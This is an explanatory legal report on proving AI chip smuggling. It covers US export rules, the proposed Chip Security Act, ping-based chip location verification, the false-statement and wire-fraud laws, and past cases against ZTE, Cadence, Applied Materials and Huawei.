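# Transfer Filings and Hardware Location Data as Evidence in AI Chip Smuggling Cases

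## What are transfer filings and attested location data, and what must a smuggling case prove?

AI chip smuggling, which export lawyers call diversion, means moving advanced processors to a country, company or use that the United States government has not authorised. Prosecutors can use two kinds of record to help prove it. A transfer filing is a declaration to a government or supplier of who is sending, receiving or holding a chip, and where. Attested location data is a record of a chip's approximate location, tied to that chip by a cryptographic signature made with a key held in the hardware.

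Export prosecutors have worked with false paperwork for decades, but location records from chips are new. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists the method that produces these records among those that nobody yet uses to check export compliance, and no known prosecution has relied on one. Any prediction of how a court would treat them therefore rests on analogies with GPS trackers, mobile-phone masts and other machine evidence. Whether it is easier to prosecute someone over a lie on a form than over a chip's location in a hardware log depends first on what the law controls and what it requires people to write down.

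### When a chip needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and it applies them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The regulations cover three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment out of the United States, such as servers sent from Texas to a company in Kuala Lumpur. A reexport is a shipment of the same goods from one foreign country to another, as when that company ships the servers on to Shenzhen. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use inside one foreign country, as when the company sells the servers to another firm in Kuala Lumpur. Foreign resellers are liable too because, in the government phrase that Avellar and Grunewald quote, "the law follows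 the goods".

Most goods can move without a licence, but whether one is needed depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. BIS gives controlled products a classification number, which is 3A090 for the most powerful data-centre chips and 4A090 for the computers that contain them. BIS says it is concerned that such chips can train models that help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and other military or intelligence work. Applications for a chip licence carry no presumption of approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

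The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a licence for advanced chips. BIS regards these countries as carrying a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter, reexporter or transferor files reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the terms.

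The rule changes what prosecutors must prove in a smuggling case. Before it, the licence requirement for a buyer in Malaysia depended chiefly on whether the buyer or its parent was headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. A front company with clean ownership papers could take delivery in an apparently lawful sale, and prosecutors had to prove that the chips went on to China or that the exporter knew they would. Now an unlicensed first shipment to a buyer outside the US exemption is itself a violation, and a licensed one leaves BIS with an application naming an end user. Investigators therefore have more records to check, including applications in which smugglers may have lied to the government.

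The same rule also applies when no chip moves. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A licence is now required when a party knows that the chips will sit in a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power (roughly that of 750 Nvidia H100 chips) to companies with headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, and even perfect location data would not reveal a violation in that case.

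### The paper trail of a sale

An ordinary chip sale creates many documents, which go to different readers. The list below draws on the checklist Avellar and Grunewald propose for auditors.

| Document | Who prepares it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | BIS |
| Electronic Export Information (EEI) | Exporter or its freight forwarder | The government's Automated Export System |
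| End-user statement | Buyer | Supplier; also BIS, if it supports a licence application |
| Purchase order and commercial invoice | Buyer and seller | Each other; customs officers see the invoice |
| Air waybill or bill of lading | Carrier or forwarder | The parties to the shipment |
| Receiving reports and inventory logs | Warehouse or data centre | Normally nobody outside the company |

EEI is the shipment declaration that the exporter must file before the goods leave. The filing system issues a transaction number as proof of filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can read the declaration, but the public cannot. The end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what, often stays with the supplier's compliance department. A buyer can therefore lie to Nvidia or Dell without submitting anything to the government, and the false-statement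 laws treat a lie to a supplier differently from a lie to the government.

BIS also has the authority to inspect the commercial papers, though it is unclear how systematically it does so. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness and expect them to catch only smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, since people can forge papers and hide behind layers of companies.

### What nobody has to file

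No general rule requires the owner of an exported chip to tell the US government when it changes hands. EEI records a chip's departure from the United States but not later transfers. A reexport or in-country transfer produces a licence application only if the seller needs a licence and applies for one, which a smuggler will not do. Licence and export files therefore show past shipments but not where the chips are today. The EAR's recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs either, except from Data Center Validated End Users, which are operators that BIS has approved in advance. These operators must keep such logs and report twice a year. The reports that the November 2026 rule requires for US-headquartered buyers are another partial exception.

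The gap is wide because chips pass through many companies. Nvidia sells some directly, some through server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, and some through a few large distributors, who sell to a scattered network of small resellers. The only record of each sale may be a private invoice. Under the EAR, Nvidia or a server builder is generally liable for a reseller's diversion only if it had "knowledge" of the plan. But under BIS guidance, warning signs in a transaction create a duty to ask questions, and a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding the answers.

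The main proposal for filling the gap is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. It would let the Commerce Department keep a registry of each covered chip's location and current end user, but would not require a notice for each resale. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 rewrite, would have let the department demand information for the registry from licence holders. A later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would extend that power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip. The Congressional Budget Office counted this duty to answer requests as a new mandate for companies that need no licence, which suggests they have little to report today. Both texts make the registry optional for the department. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip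 Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, argues that it should be compulsory because enforcement officers could use it now and treaty inspectors could use it later.

The bill's duty to report diversion has loosened over successive drafts. Under the July 2025 draft, licence holders had to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place in the licence application, had gone to another user, or had been tampered with. The March 2026 committee text, which Rehman quotes, requires the department to write a rule that includes a duty to report whenever a security check fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a destination of concern. Under Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, the rule "may include" that duty. The newer trigger would produce more reports, but each would prove less, because a check can fail when a chip is in Shenzhen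 or when someone has switched off a server for repairs. The text allows a reasonable time to find out which.

### The Chip Security Act's checks, and where the bill stands

The centre of the Act is a requirement that exported data-centre chips have a "chip security mechanism" capable of showing whether someone has diverted them. Huizenga's amendment gives four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
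- periodic written confirmations, from a US-headquartered company or another entity that the department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for;
- "ping-based location verification" through a trusted server;
- any other method that the department finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department would choose the method, which could vary by region and company. Only the ping option necessarily yields location data from the hardware. The written confirmation is in effect a transfer filing, so the Act could take full effect and prosecutors' evidence could still be mostly documents. The amendment also does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to chips for location checks. A violation of the Act would count as a violation of ECRA and carry the same penalties.

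The bill's one committee vote was probably a recorded vote of 42–0 in the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The bill's action entry, as reproduced in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, lists that vote, and *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office, gives the same count. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote instead. It dated the vote to 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder with diverting Nvidia processors to China.

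Supporters then tried to add the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga offered his text as an amendment to the House version in June. In July Senator Jim Banks's office, in *Tech* (2026), republished a news item in which unnamed sources said that a package of changes to the Senate version would include the Act. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate version had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had, for the first time, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the final package. The item does not name the Chip Security Act, which was still a proposal as of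 that date. Even if the Act passes this month, the department would have a year to write the final rule, so a binding requirement might not arrive before December 2027.

### Location data from the chip

Attested location data comes from an exchange between a chip and a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs its reply with its embedded key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. The signature ties the reply to one chip, a step that engineers call attestation, which is unrelated to the written attestations that companies sign. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and cheap because it relies on attestation features that chips already have, but they note that it gives little visibility while chips are in transit or in a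 warehouse. The timing places the chip only within a region, whose size depends on the network and on where the servers are.

### What the prosecution must prove

To convict someone of exporting a chip without a licence, prosecutors must show that the chip was a controlled item, that the defendant sent it (or tried or conspired to send it) to a destination, user or use that required a licence, and that no licence covered the shipment. They must also prove willfulness, which broadly means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, even if they couldn't name the regulation. The maximum penalty under ECRA is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation.

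The first and third elements are seldom hard to prove, because an engineer can testify to the chip's classification and BIS can search its own licence files. The parties usually dispute where the chip went and what the defendant knew. A location record can show that a chip was within range of Shenzhen on a given day, but not who sent it there or what that person believed. A signed filing that names a false end user is evidence of knowledge, because people seldom invent an end user unless they expect the real one to be a problem. But to show that the filing was false, prosecutors need other proof of where the chip went or who got it, even if that proof is only a shipping record or a co-conspirator's messages.

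The standard of proof depends on whether the case is criminal or civil. To convict, a jury must find every element proven beyond a reasonable doubt. In a civil case, BIS has to show only that a violation more likely than not occurred, and for most violations it need not prove willfulness. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, a large sum when a single server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. BIS can also impose civil penalties on foreign companies by its own decision, while a criminal case against someone abroad needs an indictment and then an arrest or extradition.

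In a criminal trial, the judge decides whether the jury may see a record, and the jury decides how much to believe it. To authenticate a record, the side offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what that side says it is. An invoice may be admitted easily but persuade no one because the defence shows that the company's invoices were routinely wrong. Conversely, the judge might exclude a signed location log whose cryptography would satisfy any engineer if no witness can explain how the system made the log and why its distance estimate is reliable.

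## Which laws punish a false statement about where a chip is going?

A person who lies about where a chip is going can face charges under the export laws and several general laws on fraud and false statements. None of these laws requires prosecutors to prove that the chip reached a forbidden destination or even left the United States. They differ mainly in who must receive the lie and what the liar must know.

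| Law | Who receives the lie | State of mind | Must an export take place? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA, criminal (50 U.S.C. 4819) | A US agency, directly or through someone else | Willful | No | 20 years and $1 million |
| ECRA and EAR, civil | A US agency, directly or through someone else | None stated | No | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater; loss of licences and export rights |
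| False export information (13 U.S.C. 305) | The Automated Export System | Knowing | No | 5 years and $10,000 per violation |
| False statements (18 U.S.C. 1001) | A federal body, directly or through someone else | Knowing and willful | No | 5 years |
| Smuggling (18 U.S.C. 554) | Nobody; the offence needs no lie | Knowing or fraudulent | No; an attempt is enough, as is handling the goods beforehand | 10 years |
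| Conspiracy to defraud the United States (18 U.S.C. 371) | The US government, directly or through someone else | An agreement to obstruct the government by deceit | No | 5 years |
| Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | Whoever gives up money or property, such as a chip supplier | Intent to defraud | No | 20 years |

For the four offences in title 18, the general criminal code, a court can also fine an individual up to $250,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

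### Lies in export paperwork

ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, bans any false or misleading representation, statement or certification to the Commerce Department or another US agency, as well as hiding a material fact. The ban applies during an investigation, in connection with an export document or a required report, or in connection with carrying out an export, reexport or in-country transfer. Section 764.2(g) of the EAR, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 764.2 Violations*, repeats the ban almost word for word.

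A false licence application is therefore a violation even if BIS refuses the licence and no server moves. A US-headquartered buyer that sends BIS a false report to keep its exemption under the November 2026 rule also breaks the ban on false statements. To convict anyone of a crime under ECRA for either false statement, prosecutors must prove that the person acted willfully.

The law on shipment declarations is narrower, but the required state of mind is easier to prove. In an affidavit for a chip smuggling case, BIS agent Fox (2025, *Criminal Complaint*) explained that exporters must file Electronic Export Information for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a licence. *Penalties for unlawful export information activities*, in the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to "knowingly" submit false or misleading information in that filing. It does not use the word "willfully",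 so an exporter who knows that the named consignee is a front has a weak defence if he says he had never heard of the export rules.

Knowingly failing to file is the same offence under section 305 as knowingly filing false information, so a smuggler cannot avoid it by omitting the declaration. The section also punishes anyone who knowingly uses the filing system to further an illegal activity, which could cover a declaration that is entirely true. But because EEI does not cover later transfers abroad, section 305 does not apply when a company in Kuala Lumpur resells its servers to a buyer in Shenzhen.

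### The general criminal laws

Section 1001 of title 18 applies more widely, to materially false statements in any matter within the jurisdiction of a federal agency, whether or not the matter concerns exports. It would cover a false answer to a BIS agent, a false licence application, or a false confirmation sent to the Commerce Department under the proposed Chip Security Act. Congress would not need to create a new offence for false statements in a new transfer filing, because section 1001 would already apply. The statement need not be made directly to the agency, so a false certificate that a supplier forwards to BIS can qualify.

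Conspiracy to defraud the United States requires at least two people who agree to obstruct a government function by dishonest means, and one of them must take a step to carry out the plan. The government need not lose money. The charge is less useful to prosecutors in export cases than it might be elsewhere, because ECRA has its own conspiracy offence with a maximum sentence four times as long. It is most useful when the plan was to hide information from BIS and prosecutors doubt they can prove a specific export violation.

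As Fox summarised it, the smuggling statute makes it a crime to export goods, or try to, contrary to any US law or regulation, or to buy, sell, hide or help move them before export while knowing of the plan. It isn't a false-statement law, but a prosecutor can argue that shipping goods under a false EEI is itself contrary to law. If a court agrees, the false filing, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, also supports a smuggling charge that carries up to ten.

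### False, misleading and immaterial statements

People can hide a chip's destination by saying something true that leaves out the important part. The Supreme Court recently made the distinction between false and misleading statements matter more. In that case, Patrick Thompson had taken three loans from one bank, totalling $219,000. After the bank failed, he disputed the bill and told the company collecting the debt that he had borrowed $110,000, which was the size of his first loan. A jury convicted him under 18 U.S.C. 1014, which punishes false statements meant to influence certain financial bodies, and the lower courts upheld the verdict, reasoning that his words were at least misleading.

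In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a law against "false" statements does not cover statements that are misleading but true. The Court noted that Congress wrote "false or misleading" in many other statutes, so it could have done the same here. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Thompson's statements were false in context. Justice Alito gave the example of a child who has eaten twelve cookies and answers "I ate three" when her mother asks whether she ate them all. Her words are literally true, but they are false as an answer to that question.

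ECRA, the EAR and section 305 all use the phrase "false or misleading", so *Thompson* should make little difference to them. Section 1001 does not contain the word "misleading". The law firm Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements From False Statement Liability* suggests that the decision could affect cases under similar criminal statutes, and section 1001 is an obvious one. Prosecutors could still use section 1001 against some misleading statements, because it also punishes fraudulent statements and concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme.

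Suppose a Malaysian reseller writes to BIS that it "delivered 64 servers to a data centre in Johor", but a week after the delivery it has a truck collect them for shipment to Shenzhen, as it had planned from the start. The statement is true but misleading, which is enough under ECRA but may not be enough under section 1001. If the reseller instead gives the Johor address on a form that asks for the final destination, the answer is false and both laws apply. Thompson's lawyers similarly conceded that his reply would have been false if someone had asked him whether he had borrowed $269,000, the full sum on the bill. A transfer filing that asks exact questions would therefore give prosecutors more charges to choose from than one that lets companies describe a sale in their own words.

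A written form also records what the person said. The Export Law Blog's *Exporter CEO Fined $52k for Alleged Misrepresentations to BIS Agents* complains that nobody records BIS interviews, so the case against an exporter can rest entirely on the agents' notes and memories. The author thinks exporters always lose such disputes. That may be right in civil cases before BIS, but a criminal jury, which needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt, has more reason to hesitate.

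A false statement may also go unpunished because it is not material. A statement is material if it is capable of influencing the decision of the body that receives it. It does not have to deceive anyone, so a false end user is material even if the BIS officer who read the application immediately recognised the lie. The destination and end user are nearly always material, because the need for a licence depends on them. The same is true of a buyer's claim to have a US headquarters or parent, if the buyer is relying on the exemption in the November 2026 rule. An error in the data centre's floor number probably would not be material.

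Materiality is an element of section 1001 and of wire fraud, but its role under the EAR is less clear. The regulation refers to falsifying or concealing a "material fact", but it does not attach the word "material" to "false or misleading representation". The Export Law Blog concludes that, in theory, BIS could fine someone even for telling an investigator that the sky is purple. *Thompson* gives that reading some support, since the justices cited an earlier decision that section 1014 has no materiality requirement because its text does not mention one. Materiality is unlikely to decide a chip case, because the lie is usually about the buyer or the destination.

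### The duty to correct an old statement

Under ECRA, a statement that was true when someone signed it can become a violation later, because a representation stays in effect after it is made. Anyone who has made one to the Commerce Department about a licence or other authorisation must notify the department in writing if a material fact or intention changes. They must do this "immediately" after receiving information from which a reasonably prudent person would know that a change has happened or may happen.

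The EAR version, set out in Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules, extends the duty to anyone who has made any representation, whether or not it relates to a licence, and requires notice to BIS and any other relevant agency. An exporter that shipped servers without needing a licence would seem to have no duty to correct its EEI under the statute, but it would have one under the regulation. If BIS charged such an exporter only with failing to correct the filing, the defence could argue that the agency had gone further than Congress did.

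For a transfer filing, the duty to correct could matter more than the ban on lying. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur applies for a licence in January and states that it will keep 64 servers in its own data centre, then sells them to another firm in June. If prosecutors relied only on the January statement, they would have to prove that the company already planned the sale when it signed, which may be impossible without internal messages. Under the duty to correct, they can focus on the company's failure to tell BIS about the June sale, which it knew about.

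The rule's effect depends on the wording of the form. If a company writes "The servers *will remain* at this address", the statement becomes false when the servers are moved. If it writes "We delivered the servers to this address on 12 January", that remains true after a resale, and the company could argue that the resale changed no fact it had represented. A government that wanted resale notices to work as a continuing promise would have to include that promise in the wording.

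The duty also falls only on people who have made a statement. A second buyer who never filed anything has nothing to correct, so the duty would not cover that buyer's unrecorded resales or any that follow. The prudent-person test helps mainly in civil cases. To convict someone for staying silent, prosecutors would still have to prove that the silence was willful, and carelessness about a customer's plans would not meet that standard.

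Location data could trigger the duty. If an exporter had told BIS that its chips were going to Johor, and a later check showed that they could not be there, the exporter would have information that would lead a prudent person to believe something had changed, and it could no longer safely rely on the original form. A company that regularly receives location results would therefore take on more legal risk than one that never checks, unless the law requires both to check.

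### When the lie goes to a supplier

Suppose a buyer in Texas tells a server maker that the machines will stay in Texas, then ships them to Shenzhen himself. The maker files no EEI and applies for no licence, because as far as it knows nothing is leaving the country. ECRA covers statements made to an agency "indirectly through any other person", which most naturally means that the lie must eventually reach an agency. A false end-user statement that stays in the maker's compliance files probably falls outside ECRA's ban on false statements.

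ECRA also forbids buying goods with knowledge that someone intends to export them illegally, and it forbids any transaction intended to evade the rules. Under those provisions, the buyer's lie to the maker is only evidence of what the buyer knew or intended, not the offence itself.

If the supplier exports the goods and unknowingly repeats the buyer's false story in its own filing, the buyer can be guilty of the false declaration. ECRA and the EAR both punish a person who causes a violation, and a general provision of the criminal code treats anyone who willfully causes a federal offence as if he had committed it himself. In the civil case behind *Manoj Bhayana, Respondent; Final Decision and Order* (2011), BIS charged Bhayana with causing or aiding a false shipper's declaration (the predecessor of EEI), and separately with lying to its agents about the shipment.

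If nobody passes the lie on, prosecutors can try wire fraud, which treats the supplier as the victim. For a long time the main obstacle to such charges on the west coast was the case of Werner Bruchhausen, a German citizen. For more than ten years he bought millions of dollars' worth of American equipment through agents who assured the makers that it would stay in the United States. The agents sent it to West Germany and on to the Soviet bloc. They described computers on export declarations as "electrical" or "meters" and gave customs officers invoices showing a tenth of the true value. Representatives of the makers testified that they would never have sold to him had they known.

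A judge sitting without a jury convicted Bruchhausen on fifteen counts of wire fraud and sentenced him to fifteen years. The Ninth Circuit reversed every count in *United States v. Bruchhausen* (1992), because the wire fraud statute protects only money and property, and the makers had received the full price. They had lost control over where their products went after the sale, but the majority did not regard that control as property. The court also rejected the argument that the government had lost property because it might have seized the goods. It noted that other statutes might cover his conduct.

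Judge Fernandez agreed with the result but not with that account of property. In his view, the property was the equipment itself, which its owner has a right to keep and to refuse to sell, even at full market price. One of the makers had demanded a certificate that its goods would stay in the country, and Bruchhausen got them by lying.

The Supreme Court came close to his view 33 years later in *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), a case about painting bridges. A contractor had won work from Pennsylvania's transport department by promising to buy about $6.4 million of paint supplies from a disadvantaged business. That business supplied no paint and passed invoices along for a fee, much as a front company does in a chip sale. The department was satisfied with the painting, and the contractor argued that nobody had lost anything. All nine justices upheld the convictions. The majority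 held that a person who obtains money or property by using a material lie to get someone into a deal can be guilty of fraud even if he pays a fair price. The opinion lists *Bruchhausen* among the appeals court decisions on the other side of the question.

Paying in full is therefore no longer a defence for a chip buyer who lies to a server maker. Prosecutors gain a charge that carries up to 20 years in prison and does not depend on the chip's classification or on whether the sale needed a licence. They must prove that the buyer intended to deceive the supplier, but not that he knew the export rules.

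Prosecutors still have to describe the property correctly. Part of *Bruchhausen* remains good law because the Supreme Court has separately held that a person's interest in having accurate information before making a decision is not property. An indictment should therefore say that the buyer obtained *servers* by fraud, not that he deprived the maker of control over their destination. Lying to BIS to get a licence should be charged under ECRA or section 1001 rather than as wire fraud, since a licence in the government's hands is not property either.

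Materiality could become the main dispute. The justices left open which test applies to wire fraud. Under the traditional test, a lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it or if the liar knew the recipient would. The government had proposed a stricter test, which requires that the lie concern the essence of the bargain. Justice Thomas, who wrote separately, doubted that the contractor's promise about paint suppliers would pass the stricter test, since the contracts were for repairing bridges. He also thought evidence of widespread, tolerated cheating could count against materiality.

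A chip buyer could also argue that the maker wanted money, the buyer wanted servers, and the end-user statement was a formality that nobody checked. The argument is weaker for the chip buyer than for the bridge contractor, because a server maker that knew of an illegal export plan could not lawfully go ahead with the sale. It would be stronger if the maker had kept shipping after being warned about the buyer. If the maker's sales staff knew where the servers were going, the defence could argue that nobody was deceived.

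### Civil cases before BIS

BIS seldom has to prove willfulness in a civil case, because ECRA's civil penalty provision does not contain the word "willfully" and the EAR's ban on false statements mentions no mental state. Other parts of the same regulation prohibit dealing in goods "with knowledge" of a violation and acting "with intent to evade", which suggests that the omission is deliberate. An exporter who names the wrong end user by honest mistake can in principle be liable, although ECRA lets the Commerce Department consider culpability and cooperation when it sets the penalty.

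The fixed sum in the penalty limit is $374,474 per violation (eCFR, *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation*, 2024). The government normally raises it every January, but did not in 2026 because a shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data that the formula requires. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget director, Vought (2026), told agencies to keep using the 2025 figures. A false EEI can bring a separate civil penalty of up to $17,412 under the shipment declaration law.

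For AI servers, the fixed sum hardly matters because twice the value of even a modest order will exceed it. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced criminal charges against a technology company owner. Civil penalties for sales of that size could exceed $600 million. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that pending legislation could increase the fines.

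BIS can also revoke a company's licences and ban it from exporting controlled goods, which may hurt a reseller more than a fine. The Commerce Department can separately deny export rights for up to ten years to anyone convicted under ECRA, section 1001, the smuggling statute or section 371. Convictions for wire fraud or under section 305 don't trigger this power, so a prosecutor who accepts a guilty plea to one of those offences alone gives up this basis for a ban.

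The procedure also favours BIS. BIS starts a case with a charging letter, and the company has 30 days to answer. If it doesn't, the administrative law judge must treat the facts in the letter as true, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*. If the company contests the case, the judge hears it without the courtroom rules of evidence and recommends a decision to a senior Commerce Department official, who can approve, change or reject it. A foreign reseller that ignores the letter can therefore lose without BIS having to prove in a hearing that the end-user statement was false, although BIS may have trouble collecting a fine if the reseller has no assets in the United States.

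## How were false end-use statements proved in earlier export cases?

In the export cases against ZTE, Cadence and Huawei, investigators relied mostly on the company's own records and on people involved in the dealings to prove that it had hidden something about its customers or business. None of these cases concerned AI chips, and few of the lies appeared on export forms. The fourth case in the table, against Applied Materials, involved no alleged lie.

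| Case | Who was told what | What contradicted it | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2014–16 | Federal agents: shipments to Iran had stopped | Corrections that ZTE began making in 2016 | Illegal exports, obstruction and false statements | Guilty plea and settlement, 2017 |
| ZTE, 2016–17 | The US government: ZTE had punished the staff responsible | Pay and bonus details, then ZTE's admission | False statements to BIS | Export ban, 2018 |
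| Cadence | Cadence's own compliance staff: a false customer name | Emails, invitation letters, an expense report, work orders | Exporting without a licence | Plea agreement and settlement, 2025 |
| Applied Materials | No alleged lie | Not applicable | Reexporting without a licence | Settlement, 2026 |
| Huawei | Banks: its Iranian business was lawful | A former engineer and an executive's admissions | Bank fraud, wire fraud and sanctions violations, among others | Jury conviction on 10 of 12 counts, 2026 |

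### Cases that ended in settlements

ZTE, a telecommunications equipment maker in Shenzhen, sold American routers, microprocessors and servers to Iran despite the US embargo. Between August 2014 and January 2016, its outside lawyers unknowingly misled federal agents by telling them that ZTE had stopped shipping to Iran in March 2012. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018), ZTE had a team of employees destroy or clean up records of later Iranian business before the lawyers and their forensic accountants could see them. Each team member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of about $150,000.

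ZTE began correcting its account in April 2016. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges that included making a false statement to federal investigators. It also admitted 380 civil violations, 96 of them for evasion during the investigation, and agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion in all. BIS suspended $300 million of that sum and a seven-year ban on dealing in US exports, provided that ZTE kept to its probation terms.

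BIS imposed the ban a year later because ZTE had lied about disciplining employees, not about where its products had gone. In two letters, ZTE had told the government that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees and officials over the violations. In February 2018 BIS asked for the current job, pay and bonus details of everyone named. ZTE then admitted that it had sent the promised reprimands only after BIS asked, and that all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses. BIS had exposed the lie by asking for records that would have existed if the letters were true. An agency designing a resale notice could use the same test by asking for facts that a delivery receipt or a bank transfer would confirm.

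ZTE argued that nobody would rationally risk the company to protect a few bonuses, and it asked for time to investigate. BIS replied that the reasons did not matter because the statements were false either way. That is sufficient in a civil case, but in a criminal trial the reasons would have been central to proving willfulness. BIS also relied on the duty to correct. ZTE had sent the first letter before its probation began, but left it uncorrected for almost a year afterwards.

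The export lawyer Clif Burns (2018) objected that the probation conditions covered monitoring, training, compliance and record-keeping, but did not mention reprimands, bonuses or the false-statement rule. BIS read the 2017 settlement as also forbidding any further violation of the EAR. No court decided who was right, because ZTE made a new deal in the summer of 2018, paid another $1 billion and got the ban lifted.

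Sales staff in China at Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design tools, hid a customer's identity from their colleagues. In February 2015 the US government added China's National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. Cadence's Shanghai subsidiary kept supplying the university under the name Central South CAD Center, through 56 sales and loans worth $45.3 million. The customer database listed the address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, which does not exist. The university's campus addresses include 54 Deya Road.

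The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025) lists many documents that connected the front's name to the university's. Staff requested training invitations for "3 customers from CSCC" (the front's initials), and the subsidiary issued letters that referred to the university. A salesman's expense report gave both names for the same customer. Engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate, and one technician called a site he visited a "military based campus".

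The most damaging document was an email that the head of sales in China sent a few months after the listing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* (2025), he told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". The email shows that he knew the real name would cause trouble, whereas a wrong address alone could be a clerical error.

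Neither BIS nor the prosecutors charged Cadence with making a false statement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2025), the criminal charging document, contains one count of conspiring to export without a licence. Most of the civil charges allege that Cadence had "reason to know" who the real customer was, which includes being aware that a fact is highly probable. The false name was therefore evidence of Cadence's knowledge rather than an offence in itself. Cadence asked the customer in January 2019 for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, but the charges do not depend on any reply.

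BIS fined Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing machines, even more, though it did not allege that the company had lied. In September 2020 BIS told the company that it needed a licence to send certain goods to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Applied Materials then began building machines partly in Massachusetts, finishing them in South Korea and sending them on to SMIC without a licence. At the same time, it was applying for licences to ship such machines directly.

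In its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted that the company's trade staff had misunderstood the law. The staff believed that enough work in South Korea would turn the machines into foreign goods, a test they had borrowed from customs law that does not appear in the EAR. BIS charged 54 unlicensed reexports and two attempts. Its case depended on the machines' legal origin, since the company's own records showed who had bought them and where they had gone.

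Applied Materials' penalty of $252.5 million was twice the value of the goods, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described as the legal maximum. Cadence's civil penalty of $95.3 million was slightly more than twice the value of its sales and loans to the front. Hiding the customer therefore seems to have had little effect on the civil penalty. It mattered more in the criminal case, where prosecutors needed evidence of willfulness. Willfulness would be hard to prove if a company had sincerely misread the rules, as BIS described at Applied Materials.

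All three companies admitted the conduct, but their admissions are weak evidence of how easily the government would have won at trial. ZTE wrote that the ban would "effectively destroy the Company", so it had a strong reason to settle even if it thought it had a defence. Cadence negotiated both the charge and the punishment. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), the judge must impose the agreed sentence if he accepts the deal, and Cadence got 20 per cent off the maximum fine, partly for cooperating.

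Cadence did not get full credit for cooperating because it had not volunteered relevant messages or offered interviews with certain employees in China. Without the company's help, American investigators might have struggled to reach those employees. The sales chief's email would have hurt Cadence with any jury, but a smuggling ring with no US headquarters would have less reason to hand over such an email.

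### Cases that went to trial

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, contested the charges against it. On 24 November 2026, a Brooklyn jury convicted it of bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations and conspiring to steal trade secrets, among other charges (Freifeld, 2026, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*). The jury acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy and conspiring to obstruct justice.

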